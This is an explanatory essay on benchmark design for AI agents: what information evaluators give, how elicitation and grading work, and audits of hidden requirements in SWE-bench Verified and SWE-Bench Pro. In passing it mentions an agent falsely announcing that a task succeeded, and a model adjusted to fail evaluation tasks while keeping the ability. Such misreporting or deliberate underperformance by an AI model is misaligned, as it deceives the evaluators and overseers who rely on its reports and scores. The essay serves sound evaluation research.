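# Fair information provision in AI agent benchmarks

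## What an agent is told during a benchmark

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in an environment over many steps. It might fix a bug in a codebase, book a flight through a website, play a game or operate laboratory equipment. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for agents, with a way to decide whether an agent has done them. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers, buyers and governments use those scores as evidence of what the model can do.

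An agent's score depends on both the model and what the evaluator (the person or organisation that sets up and runs the test) tells the agent. One evaluator might state only the goal. Another might add the rules of the environment, a manual, a recommended method, an exact description of the situation at every step and a reason whenever an action fails. Both can publish their results under the same benchmark name, and a reader who sees only the two scores cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the models.

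### How a run works

Suppose the street supply to a small office building failed overnight. It is back, but the building is still dark, and an agent has to restart the power from a control panel of an unfamiliar design. The panel is simulated in a web browser, much like the eight scientific instruments in *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The panel has one large switch labelled M, three medium ones (F1 to F3), twelve small ones (B1 to B12), a black button labelled RST and a row of lamps.

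The front of the panel shows none of what makes this job difficult. The building's backup batteries ran out during the night, which engaged an emergency power-off, and no switch will stay on until someone presses RST. This arrangement is real. Fermilab's *Controls Power Outage Response*, a checklist for staff at an American particle physics laboratory, warns that once the batteries are exhausted, nothing in the room will come back on before a reset. M is the main breaker, and each F switch is a feeder that supplies four B switches. They must be turned on in that order, because a breaker on this panel trips if it closes while one below it is already on. EC&M's *Power outage preparation part 4*, advice for electricians, also recommends restarting from the main breaker down, so that no breaker closes under load. The ventilation fans on B11 and B12 must be started separately, because a large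 motor briefly draws several times its normal current when it starts, and M trips if both fans start together.

The environment is the simulated panel and its wiring. Its state is its true condition at a given moment, including the position of every switch, the current in every circuit, and whether the emergency power-off is engaged. An observation is the part of the state the agent receives. Here, it might be a screenshot that shows the switches and lamps but not the emergency power-off.

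A language model only produces text, so it needs software to operate a panel. This software is called a harness, or by many authors a scaffold. It sends the model the instruction and the first screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as "switch on M". The harness turns those words into a mouse click, the simulator updates its state, and the harness sends the model a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the agent signals that it has finished or runs out of steps. Zou and colleagues run their instruments this way, with one action per screenshot. They limit their tests of single stages of a procedure to 50 steps.

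A model can do nothing without a harness, so a test of an agent always tests both, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer et al., 2026), a collection of results from 30 benchmarks, goes further and defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold. The evaluation harness is separate software that hands out the tasks, records the runs and collects the grades.

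At the end a grader decides whether the agent did the task. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. For the panel it is a program that reads the simulator's final state, because an agent can announce that the power is back when it isn't. It makes five checks: the emergency power-off is released, M is on, all three feeders are on, the ten ordinary circuits are live, and both fans are running. Write each check as *r*, equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The strictest way of combining them is to multiply:

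S = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

so that S is 1 only if every check passes. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so the evaluator runs many attempts, or trials. The success rate is the share of trials in which S is 1. A partial-progress score is more forgiving, and the simplest kind is the average of the five checks.

The rule for counting a trial as a success can greatly change an agent's score. Suppose an agent always releases the emergency power-off, switches on M and the feeders, and then runs out of steps. It passes three of five checks in every trial, so its partial progress is 60%, but its success rate is 0% if success requires passing all five. A second agent never discovers what RST does, passes no checks, and also has a success rate of 0%. This is a floor effect, meaning scores are so close to zero that the test cannot separate models or causes of failure. If the evaluator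 counted any trial with at least three passes as a success, which Krsteski and colleagues call a threshold rule, the first agent's success rate would rise to 100% with no change in its behavior.

### The kinds of information

To understand a score, a reader therefore has to know how the evaluator graded the agent and what the evaluator told it, which includes more than the opening instruction.

The agent needs a goal. A high-level objective, such as "Restore power to the whole building", states the goal without rules, method or hints. Evaluators disagree about how much more to tell the agent, mostly because they want different things from the score. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) favours briefly stating the end result and leaving the agent to work out how to achieve it.

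A manual explains how an environment or tool works without solving the task. The manual for the panel would describe the emergency power-off, the three levels of breaker and the fans. It would be just as useful to someone who wanted to shut down a single floor. A hint addresses a particular obstacle in this task, for example "if M will not stay on, look at the black button".

Method guidance is instruction on how to do the task. It can be as brief as a single technique ("work from the largest switch to the smallest") or as complete as a numbered procedure with 20 steps. It sometimes overlaps with the manual. For example, "A breaker trips if it closes while one below it is on" is a rule of the panel, but it also gives the agent most of what it needs to work out the correct order.

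The evaluator also decides how to present the available actions. The agent might have only a mouse and have to find each switch on the screen by its coordinates. It might have named commands such as "switch on M". Or the harness might list only the commands that would currently change something, which helps the agent much more than it might seem. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) studies text adventures, in which the player types commands in ordinary English. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands, and the paper estimates that perhaps a hundred would have any effect in a given situation. Its software can find the effective ones by trying candidates and checking the game's hidden state for changes. On the panel, such a list would leave out M and include RST, so the agent would hardly need to know that an emergency power-off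 exists.

Observations can range from a blurry screenshot, to a text list of every switch, to facts an operator couldn't see from the front of the panel. Feedback is what the agent learns after an action. For example, if the agent tries switch M too early, the harness might return only the next screenshot, the word "failed", or a full explanation of what blocked the switch.

Benchmarks normally keep the answers from the agent. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for instance, keeps the reference files in a folder that the agent cannot see. A hidden requirement, by contrast, is something the grader checks that the evaluator did not tell the agent about and that the agent could not reasonably infer. Suppose the panel's grader also looked for a logbook entry. The demand would be realistic, because Fermilab's checklist instructs staff to document every step, but nobody could infer it from "restore power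 to the whole building".

The last kind of information is the record of the agent's earlier steps, which is easy to overlook because it comes from the agent itself. During a run, a model has access to its earlier steps only through what the harness sends back to it. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, lists managing this context among the functions of an agent's harness. The harness may resend the whole record of actions and observations, the last few steps, a summary, or notes that the agent wrote for itself. An agent without this record may repeat at step 30 an action it already tried at step 2.

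A benchmark can also provide any of this information on request. The prompt in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives the agent an objective and a set of tools. Separate tools fetch an overview of the task, a list of actions, a description of one action, the current state and the history. The agent can access nearly everything, but it has to decide to request it.

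An information condition is everything the evaluator tells or shows the agent in one version of a test. The task and grading stay the same across versions. In an oracle condition, which is used for diagnosis, the evaluator gives the agent correct information that it normally has to find out for itself. For example, the evaluator could tell the agent at every step whether the emergency power-off is engaged, and change nothing else.

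### One panel under three conditions

With a high-level objective only, the agent would receive a screenshot and something like this:

> The building has no power. Restore power to the whole building from the control panel. You can click, press keys and wait. You have 60 actions.

Even this version has to tell the agent how to act. If the agent clicks M, the next screenshot shows M in the off position again. To succeed, the agent has to notice that the click had no lasting effect, suspect a cause it cannot see, and experiment. Success would be good evidence that the agent can work out an unfamiliar system (or that it saw similar panels in its training data). Failure is much harder to interpret, because the agent may never have thought of an emergency power-off, or it may equally have misread the screenshot, clicked a few pixels to the left of the switch, or forgotten what it had already tried.

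In the second version the evaluator keeps all of that and adds a manual:

> The emergency power-off engages when the backup batteries run out. While it is engaged, no breaker will stay on. RST releases it. M is the main breaker. F1, F2 and F3 are feeders. F1 supplies B1 to B4, F2 supplies B5 to B8, and F3 supplies B9 to B12. A breaker trips if it closes while a breaker below it is on. B11 and B12 supply the ventilation fans. Each fan draws a heavy current for five seconds after it starts. If both start together, M trips.

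An agent with the manual still has to work out how the general rules apply to the panel in front of it and put its actions in order. Nothing in the manual indicates that the batteries ran out last night, or that three of the switches stayed on when the power failed and have to be turned off before M can close. But because the manual gives the agent the rules, success here is not evidence that the agent could have discovered them.

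The third version drops the manual. Instead, the agent receives the full state in words at every step:

> The street supply is normal, and the emergency power-off is engaged. M, F1 and F3 are off, and F2 is on. Breakers B3 and B7 are on, and all other B breakers are off. The current through M is zero.

It also receives an explanation of each error. Trying M at once would produce the first of these messages, and trying it again after pressing RST would produce the second:

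> M did not stay on, because the emergency power-off is engaged.

> M tripped, because F2 was already on.

This agent never has to interpret a picture or diagnose a fault. It does not have the manual, but it can learn most of the manual's contents by breaking the rules one at a time and reading the error messages, if it has actions to spare and the harness keeps the messages in its record. If the harness resent only the latest step, the agent would lose each explanation almost immediately. This version also differs from the first in both the observations and the feedback, so if the success rate rose from 5% to 80%, nobody could tell from those two numbers which change was responsible.

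### When two scores are not comparable

The building, the wiring, the starting position and the five checks are the same in all three versions. Whether they are the same *task* depends on the definition. Krsteski and colleagues define a task as an instruction together with a starting state, and by that definition new wording makes a new task. *EA-Bench* (2026) separates the two. There a base task contains data D and a parameter θ, which fixes the true facts and the user's requirements. Each version *v* of the test then gives the agent a packet of instructions and materials made from them:

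Pᵥ = Φᵥ(D, θ)

For the panel, D and θ would cover the wiring and the meaning of "restored", and Φ would be the evaluator's decision about what to pass on to the agent. This framing is more useful for varying the information and seeing how the score changes. It has to be extended somewhat to cover a whole information condition, because the detail of the observations, the feedback and the agent's record also matter once the run has started.

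Published scores often come without these details. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that evaluators who use the same benchmark name may run different versions or implement it differently. Four software packages use four different prompts even for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with fixed questions and answers. Implementations of an agent benchmark can differ in many more ways, since the harness adds its own prompts and tools. In 2019, Hausknecht and colleagues listed the optional aids in their text adventures as "handicaps", including the list of effective commands and access to the hidden state. They reported which ones each of their agents used and asked other researchers to do the same.

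Agents need not all receive identical words. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), comparability depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. A comparison of models should keep everything except the model the same, while a comparison of complete agents can let each developer bring its own harness under common external rules. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, takes a similar position, though it concentrates on simpler tests than agent benchmarks. It calls for the same scoring for everyone but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best that each model can do.

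If one model restarts the building in 70% of trials and another in 20%, the first may be more capable, or it may have been given the manual. A reader can find out which by checking the set-up. Deciding how much to tell the agent is harder. An evaluator who says too little about the panel may be measuring whether the agent happens to press the black button, while one who says too much may be measuring whether it can copy out a procedure.

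## Deciding what the score should show

Whether a test condition is fair depends on the claim someone wants to make from the score. Suppose an evaluator gives every agent the manual for the panel. The scores are useful to a facilities company that plans to give its own agents the same manual, but a researcher who wants to know whether the models can work out unfamiliar equipment learns almost nothing from them. The amount of information is the same in both cases, so it cannot be what makes the test fair.

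For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, and define what they want to measure, before they choose a benchmark or write a prompt. Most evaluators of agents want to know one of three things: whether an agent can discover rules and goals unaided, what a model can do at its best, or how an agent will perform in real use. What they should tell the agent depends on which of these they want to know.

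### Discovering the rules unaided

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of the gap between AI and human general intelligence, makes the clearest case for withholding information. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The agent sees the grid and picks an action without being told the rules or what counts as winning. Every model gets the same short prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains how to reply.

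The foundation takes general intelligence to be a system's ability to deal with problems it was not specifically designed or trained for. It argues that an agent in a real environment is rarely given information and has to act to get it. The test therefore partly measures how well an agent explores, works out how things behave and chooses a goal, and instructions would leave it less of this to do. The foundation objects to harnesses built for these games for the same reason. A developer can raise the score by writing good strategies into a harness, but the increase reflects the developer's intelligence, not the model's.

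Withholding instructions makes sense only if someone can do the task without them, and ARC Prize takes steps to ensure this. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. The panel would break that rule, since an agent that knows RST usually means "reset" has a large head start. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Ten members of the public tried each game without a briefing, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that some people solved each game, and a typical person might not finish them all.

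A low score in this design has too many possible causes. As on the panel, the agent may have misread the screen or forgotten what it learned, but here it may also have used many more actions than the human baseline. The score for a completed level is the square of the ratio of the baseline's action count to the agent's, up to a cap, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1%.

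ARC Prize partly answers this objection. Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a handcrafted one, but 0.0% on another game either way. ARC Prize concludes that the model could read the grid and that handcrafted help does not carry over to new games. Both conclusions seem reasonable, though two games is a small sample. But the first result also supports the objection, because the score of zero did not show that the model could play the game well once somebody had supplied a strategy.

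The foundation has since moved towards reporting more than one condition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differ mainly in how the harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning. It argues that one score shows how models compare through one minimal interface, and the other shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Reporting both answers the objection better than any defence of a single score. A high score with no instructions is good evidence of discovery, but evaluators need a second run under another condition before they can attribute a low score to a failure to discover.

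### The best a model can do

Someone judging whether a model is dangerous has a different worry, which is that a low score will give false reassurance. The model might fail because the evaluator's prompt was confusing, then succeed when a criminal writes a better one. Elicitation means using better prompts, tools or harnesses to bring out abilities a model already has. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that evaluators who skip this work may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

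METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, adds two reasons in its guidelines on elicitation. People may modify a model after the test, for example if its developer releases it openly or somebody steals it. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test's specific tasks while keeping most of the relevant ability. An evaluator who actively tries to bring out that ability is more likely to detect this.

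The evaluator doesn't have to tell the agent everything. METR's guidelines separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones, with a middle category for failures whose fixes help on some tasks and hurt on others. A failure is spurious if it has little to do with ability and is easy to fix. For example, the harness might cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might not know today's date or how its tools work. The evaluator should correct these problems even during the final test. Real failures have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce them on separate practice tasks, then has to accept those that remain.

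METR distinguishes cases of missing information by whether adding one piece of text to every task's prompt would solve the problem. An explanation of how to click on a screenshot would qualify, but "Press RST first" would not, because it helps with only one task.

The panel's manual is hard to classify under this rule. If all 100 tasks in a suite use the same panel, the manual is general information and could go into every prompt, but if each task uses a different device, it would help with only one. When the concern is a specific danger, it may be better to base the choice on what the feared user would have. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to the skills, knowledge and resources of different kinds of malicious actor. An attacker who wanted to black out this building would presumably start by looking for the manual, so a test of that danger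 should include it.

An evaluator who keeps improving the prompt until the agent succeeds can be accused of measuring their own ingenuity. METR accepts that evaluators following its guidelines can overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious. Evaluators usually guard against this by tuning the prompts on some tasks and reporting the score on others. As a starting point, the International Network suggests exploring with a handful of tasks, then using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. It calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. METR currently takes a similar approach, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small practice set, then runs each task in a larger set six times.

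This deals well with prompts that fit a few tasks too closely, but it does not help if all the tasks depend on the same hidden information. If every task used the panel, an evaluator could find during tuning that a line about RST improves the score, and that line would work just as well on the reported tasks. Somebody still has to read the prompt and decide whether it gives away part of what the test should measure.

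Even when an evaluator tries to find a model's upper limit, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If an agent succeeds in 40% of trials, the model can do at least that well with that harness and prompt. To argue that the model could not do much better, the evaluator also has to judge what further effort would achieve. METR asks evaluators to make that judgement explicit by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. In 2024, METR described its guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet used in a full evaluation.

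### Performance in real use

A buyer may have no interest in what a model could do for the world's best prompt writer. The buyer wants to know how an agent will perform with the instructions, documents and tools it will have at work. For this purpose, the International Network recommends that the prompt format, style of interaction and difficulty of the tasks resemble real use as far as is practical. If the building manager keeps the panel's manual in a drawer, the agent should have it. If the real panel never explains why a breaker tripped, the simulated one should not explain it either. (Workers can also ask questions, so an agent might need some way to ask for what is missing.)

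In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) take this approach to agents that help scientists. Their suite has more than 2,400 problems, many inspired by requests people had made to a working research assistant. They worry that higher scores may not bring real benefit if benchmarks do not draw on real use.

Real use is hard to imitate because it varies so much. One building manager would give the agent a manual and a wiring diagram, while another would type "power's out, please fix". A benchmark that supplies both documents may poorly predict how the agent would perform for the second manager. Somebody who has worked in the building for ten years also knows things about it that nobody wrote down, so an evaluator could not supply them even in principle.

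METR's software tasks illustrate this problem. They are self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both agents and people, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with an existing code base. METR (2026) lists low context and clear definition among the ways its benchmarks differ from the real world. METR therefore narrows its claim. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little context could complete in two hours, and warns that success on eight-hour tasks does not mean an agent can do what an experienced professional does in a day. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, which is a reason to expect its scores to overstate how well they would do on real work.

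Narrowing the claim seems right more generally. A benchmark cannot imitate every workplace, but its developers can name the kind of user they have in mind, and the score can then support a prediction about that user. Realistic benchmarks can still give reproducible results. Bragg and colleagues give agents search tools as good as those in real products, but limit the search to papers published before a fixed date so that new publications do not change the answers.

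### Fairness between models, with people and toward the claim

People who call a benchmark unfair may mean different things. Bragg and colleagues are concerned with fairness between models and between agents. If two agents search different collections of papers, nobody can tell whether the winner is more capable or has better sources, so they give both agents the same tools.

However, equal treatment does not always have equal effects. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested models on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar, and varied how demanding the test format was. More demanding formats lowered scores most for models with fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and less training data. A clumsy interface can therefore exaggerate the gap between two models even when both have to use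 it. This might well happen on the panel if every agent had to find the switches by their coordinates. Whether that matters depends on what the score is for. If the agents will have to use a mouse at work, the buyer wants to see that gap.

Comparisons with people go wrong more easily, because people tend to receive help that nobody thinks of as part of the test. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) give an example from linguistics in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated nested sentences. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no guidance. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

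Agent evaluators have tried to avoid this mistake in different ways. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the agents, whereas ARC Prize gives instructions to neither. ARC Prize also cautions against comparing its human testers with runs in which GPT-6 Astra could write and execute code, because the testers had no such tools. Even identical instructions may not be enough. Under METR's guidelines, a task has a bug if people were implicitly using information that the agent cannot access. For example, a person at a real panel might hear a relay click when RST releases the emergency power-off, but an agent that sees only screenshots would miss it.

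A benchmark can be fair in both of these ways and still not fairly test the claim its score is used to support. Suppose the evaluator gives every model and every human tester a numbered procedure for restarting the panel. The comparison between them is fair, but a high score would not justify claiming that the models can troubleshoot electrical equipment. Conversely, if a company tests its product with its own special harness, the score does not allow a fair comparison of models, but it may be a fair test of whether this product can restart this panel. When these kinds of fairness conflict, the evaluator should start from the claim, since it determines which differences in treatment matter.

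### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists faced a similar problem long before there were AI agents. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, a system's underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance, what the system does when prompted to use it. For example, babies stare longer at objects that float without support, as if surprised, which suggests that they know something about gravity even though they drop their toys. Staring requires no skill with their hands, so it tests this knowledge better than whether they drop toys.

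Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to one named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. After that, it was safer to conclude that more than a chimpanzee's voice kept it from learning a language.

Firestone mostly discusses programs that label images, but much of the argument applies to agents. An agent that knows the right order for the breakers but clicks a few pixels to the left of each switch is in the same position as the babies. The evaluator can replace the mouse with named commands and see whether the success rate rises. Anyone can excuse a favourite model's failure by imagining a hint that would have helped. The Nim experiment suggests instead naming the suspected obstacle, removing it and running the test again. If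 the score stays low, the excuse was probably wrong.

The distinction does not determine which obstacles an evaluator should remove. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under fair testing conditions", meaning conditions in which factors outside the ability in question, called auxiliary factors, do not interfere. To apply this definition, the evaluator must first decide what the ability includes, and people disagree about that. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which models do badly without tools. Better measurement of the same puzzles would not settle this, because the dispute is about whether counting is part of the ability. On the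 panel, discovering the emergency power-off is an auxiliary factor if the claim is about switching on breakers in the right order, but it is the main thing to measure if the claim is about diagnosing faults.

With agents, unlike babies and chimpanzees, the obstacle may also lie in the harness. If the harness discards the record of earlier steps, the model may have the competence even though the agent does not. A researcher comparing models should fix the harness, but a buyer who would receive the same harness should count the failure.

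Finally, competence matters more for some purposes than for others. An agent that restarts the building in one trial out of ten has shown some ability to do the job. A security evaluator might reasonably worry about an attacker who can try many times, but a building manager who needs the lights on this morning has little use for such an agent. People testing for danger usually want to know about competence, while people predicting real use want to know about performance, including how often the agent fails for superficial reasons.

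### Matching the information to the purpose

The table assumes that the agent always knows how to act and how to reply, and that the grader has no hidden requirements.

| Purpose | What to supply | What to withhold | What a low score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether the agent can discover rules and goals unaided | An environment that people can work out without a briefing, and some way for the agent to keep what it learns | Rules, manual, hints and method. The goal too, if the claim includes finding it | The agent did not discover enough, or did so too slowly, under these conditions. To conclude that discovery was the obstacle, the evaluator must first rule out problems with perception, controls and memory |
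| Find out what the model can do at its best | A strong harness, clear explanations of the tools, general advice, and any documents that the relevant user would have | Solutions, and hints aimed at individual test tasks | This effort did not bring out the ability. The model probably lacks it only if the effort was serious and the remaining failures have no easy fix |
| Predict performance in real use | The instructions, documents, tools and feedback that a named kind of user would provide | Anything that user would not have, such as the exact state or explanations that the real system does not give | The agent would probably perform badly for that user. It might do much better with other information or another harness |

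## Telling the agent everything the grader checks

A hidden requirement spoils a test, whatever the evaluator wants to learn. If the panel's grader checks for a logbook entry that nobody mentioned, an agent could work out the whole panel, restart the building and still score zero. That zero would not show a failure of discovery, because nothing in the environment pointed to a logbook. It would also show little about the model's limits, since one more sentence in the prompt would have fixed the problem. And it would be a poor guide to real use, because although real requests are often vague, a manager who wanted a logbook entry could ask for one and have it a minute later.

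### A correct solution that fails

The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a 2023 coding benchmark whose tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. Each task starts with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that a project's developers have since dealt with. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but it never sees the developers' unit tests, which are small programs that check whether parts of the code behave correctly. The grader then runs these tests. Some of them fail on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass.

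OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task about pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The task is to make the diagrams show type hints, the notes in which a programmer declares what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The issue given to the agent doesn't mention that name, but the test file imports it. An agent that fixes the diagrams correctly but calls its function something else gets an import error, and none of the tests in that file run.

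Hidden requirements can also be whole pieces of work. In another task, developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function called `nthroot_mod` with a single change. The task description covers only one fault, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI listed both problems, overly specific tests and underspecified issues, among the faults of the original benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, three per task, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Model developers then reported SWE-bench Verified scores for major releases.

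In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, as with `get_annotation`, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other problems.

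The 59% error rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which were tasks that a strong model tended to fail. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark, and did not cover the other 362. This helps explain why Epoch AI, in an earlier review, called the error rate relatively low. An error rate of this size matters little when the best agents solve a third of the tasks. But by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%. If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score was about 84%, and those tasks accounted for most of the gap between the best score and 100%.

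Some models passed tasks of this kind anyway, which is a worse problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django, the software in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1, evidently drawn from its training data. A hidden requirement in a public benchmark therefore gives a model trained on the original fix an advantage over a model that programs better but was not trained on it. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, stopped reporting scores, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

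### Writing the requirements into the task

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) already addressed unstated names and behaviours by having people rewrite the descriptions of its 1,865 tasks, which come from 41 code repositories. Each task has a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue and a list of requirements based on the tests. Where the tests call new functions or classes by name, the description also includes an interface that gives their names, locations, inputs and outputs.

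One task concerns Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book. The problem statement is a request to add Google Books as a fallback source of book information. The requirements add details that an agent could hardly guess, such as the exact web address for one kind of request. They also specify choices that competent programmers might make differently. For example, if Google Books returns several matches for one book number, the code must log a warning and skip the book.

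Deng and colleagues then removed the requirements and interfaces and ran two 2025 models on the problem statements alone:

| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two thirds of their score, and the gap between them shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. This must explain some of it, since the tests expect particular names. But the requirements also make the work easier, because an agent that knows which functions to write, and in which files, has less to design and fewer chances to misunderstand the request. The experiment cannot separate these effects. To do that, someone would have to read the patches that agents wrote from the problem statement alone and count how many were correct but failed the tests.

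The longer descriptions did not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited the 731 public tasks. An automated review judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. Some prompts still left out requirements that the tests enforced and that an agent could not reasonably infer, while others pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

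The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks, which would be impossible if all of the broken 30% were unpassable. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The faults therefore lower the score on some tasks and raise it on others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

OpenAI attributes much of this to where the tasks come from. Developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) to check that one change, possibly after a long discussion, not to define what every correct solution must do. An evaluator who reuses these tests has to work out afterwards what the developers had agreed on, and will probably miss some of it.

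### When some agents already know the criteria

A hidden requirement can be unfair between agents even when they all face the same one. AstaBench, a suite of scientific research tasks, provides an example. In October 2025, Bragg and colleagues changed the instructions for its paper-search tasks to reflect the scoring criteria more fairly. General-purpose agents improved on one of the two search benchmarks, PaperFindingBench, but had mixed results on the other. The cost of running the agents roughly doubled on both.

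Paper Finder, a specialised search agent, and Asta v0, a broader agent, were unaffected because they had overridden that part of the instructions with their own. Both came from the institute that built the benchmark. Before the change, Paper Finder scored more than twice as much on PaperFindingBench as its closest rival, a simple general agent of a type called ReAct. In the results that Bragg and colleagues published afterwards, it scored about one and a half times as much, 39.7 to 26.4. The main conclusions stood, but part of Paper Finder's original lead had come from the wording of the task.

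This is likely to happen whenever developers build an agent for a particular benchmark, because they can read the grader's code and write its requirements into their prompts, while a general agent has only the instructions. Bragg and colleagues' own principles for benchmarks call for complete task instructions so that an agent can take part without anyone adapting it to the tasks.

### Checking that a task is solvable as stated

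*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers evaluators an Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. The `get_annotation` test violates outcome validity, because the grader reports a failure when the agent has solved the problem. The missing two thirds of the `nthroot_mod` task violate task validity, because an agent could not know that the other two faults were part of the job, however well it could program.

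Several of the checks concern hidden requirements. Evaluators should verify that each task is solvable and the reference answer is correct. If a program compares the agent's answer with a reference, the task should state the required format. Zhu and colleagues mention a mathematics dataset whose grader assumed answers would begin with "Answer:", and an earlier analysis in which unstated assumptions about format lowered scores by 5.3%. A grader that inspects the final state of an environment should accept every state a successful agent could reach. When Zhu and colleagues applied the full checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

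The checklist also recommends an oracle solver, a program that completes every task automatically. (This is not an oracle condition.) An oracle solver can catch broken software, but it cannot show that the task description is sufficient. A task is solvable as stated only if someone who has seen nothing beyond the agent's materials can solve it. Zhu and colleagues passed SWE-bench Verified on solvability because each issue came with a developer's fix that could serve as the solver. OpenAI published its audit seven months later. The developer's fix passes the pyreverse tests because the same change introduced both the tests and the function they require, `get_annotation`. A script that restarts the panel and fills in the logbook would also pass the panel's grader every time if the same person had written both the script and the grader.

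### Whether disclosure gives the answer away

An evaluator might object that listing every criterion would give away much of the solution. In the panel task, for example, one of the grader's five checks is that the emergency power-off is released. If the agent were told this, the task could no longer test whether it can discover the emergency power-off on its own.

But that check is not a hidden requirement, because an agent cannot restore the power without passing it. The agent can infer the criterion from the goal, even if it struggles to work out how to meet it. The logbook check is different, because an agent can restore power to the whole building and still fail it. For each check, the evaluator can ask whether a solution could satisfy everything the agent was told and still fail. If so, the evaluator should state the requirement or remove the check. Otherwise, the agent doesn't need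 to be told about it.

The rule requires telling the agent what counts as success, but not how to achieve it. For example, "Every circuit must be live, and the logbook must list each switch you turned on" states what the grader checks without giving the order in which to turn on the breakers. Deng and colleagues similarly say that their requirements describe expected behaviour without prescribing an implementation.

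The interface for the Open Library task reveals a fair part of the original developer's design. It names the functions that fetch, process and store the Google Books data, gives the file that each belongs in, and includes a class for processing requests from a queue. Deng and colleagues count editing the wrong file as one of the ways agents fail, but an agent that is told the files has much less searching to do. Because the tests call those functions by name, disclosing what they check means disclosing the design too. If stating a criterion reveals something the benchmark was meant to measure, it is usually better to rewrite the test. For example, a test that requested a book through the website's existing address and inspected the stored record would not require the description to name any functions.

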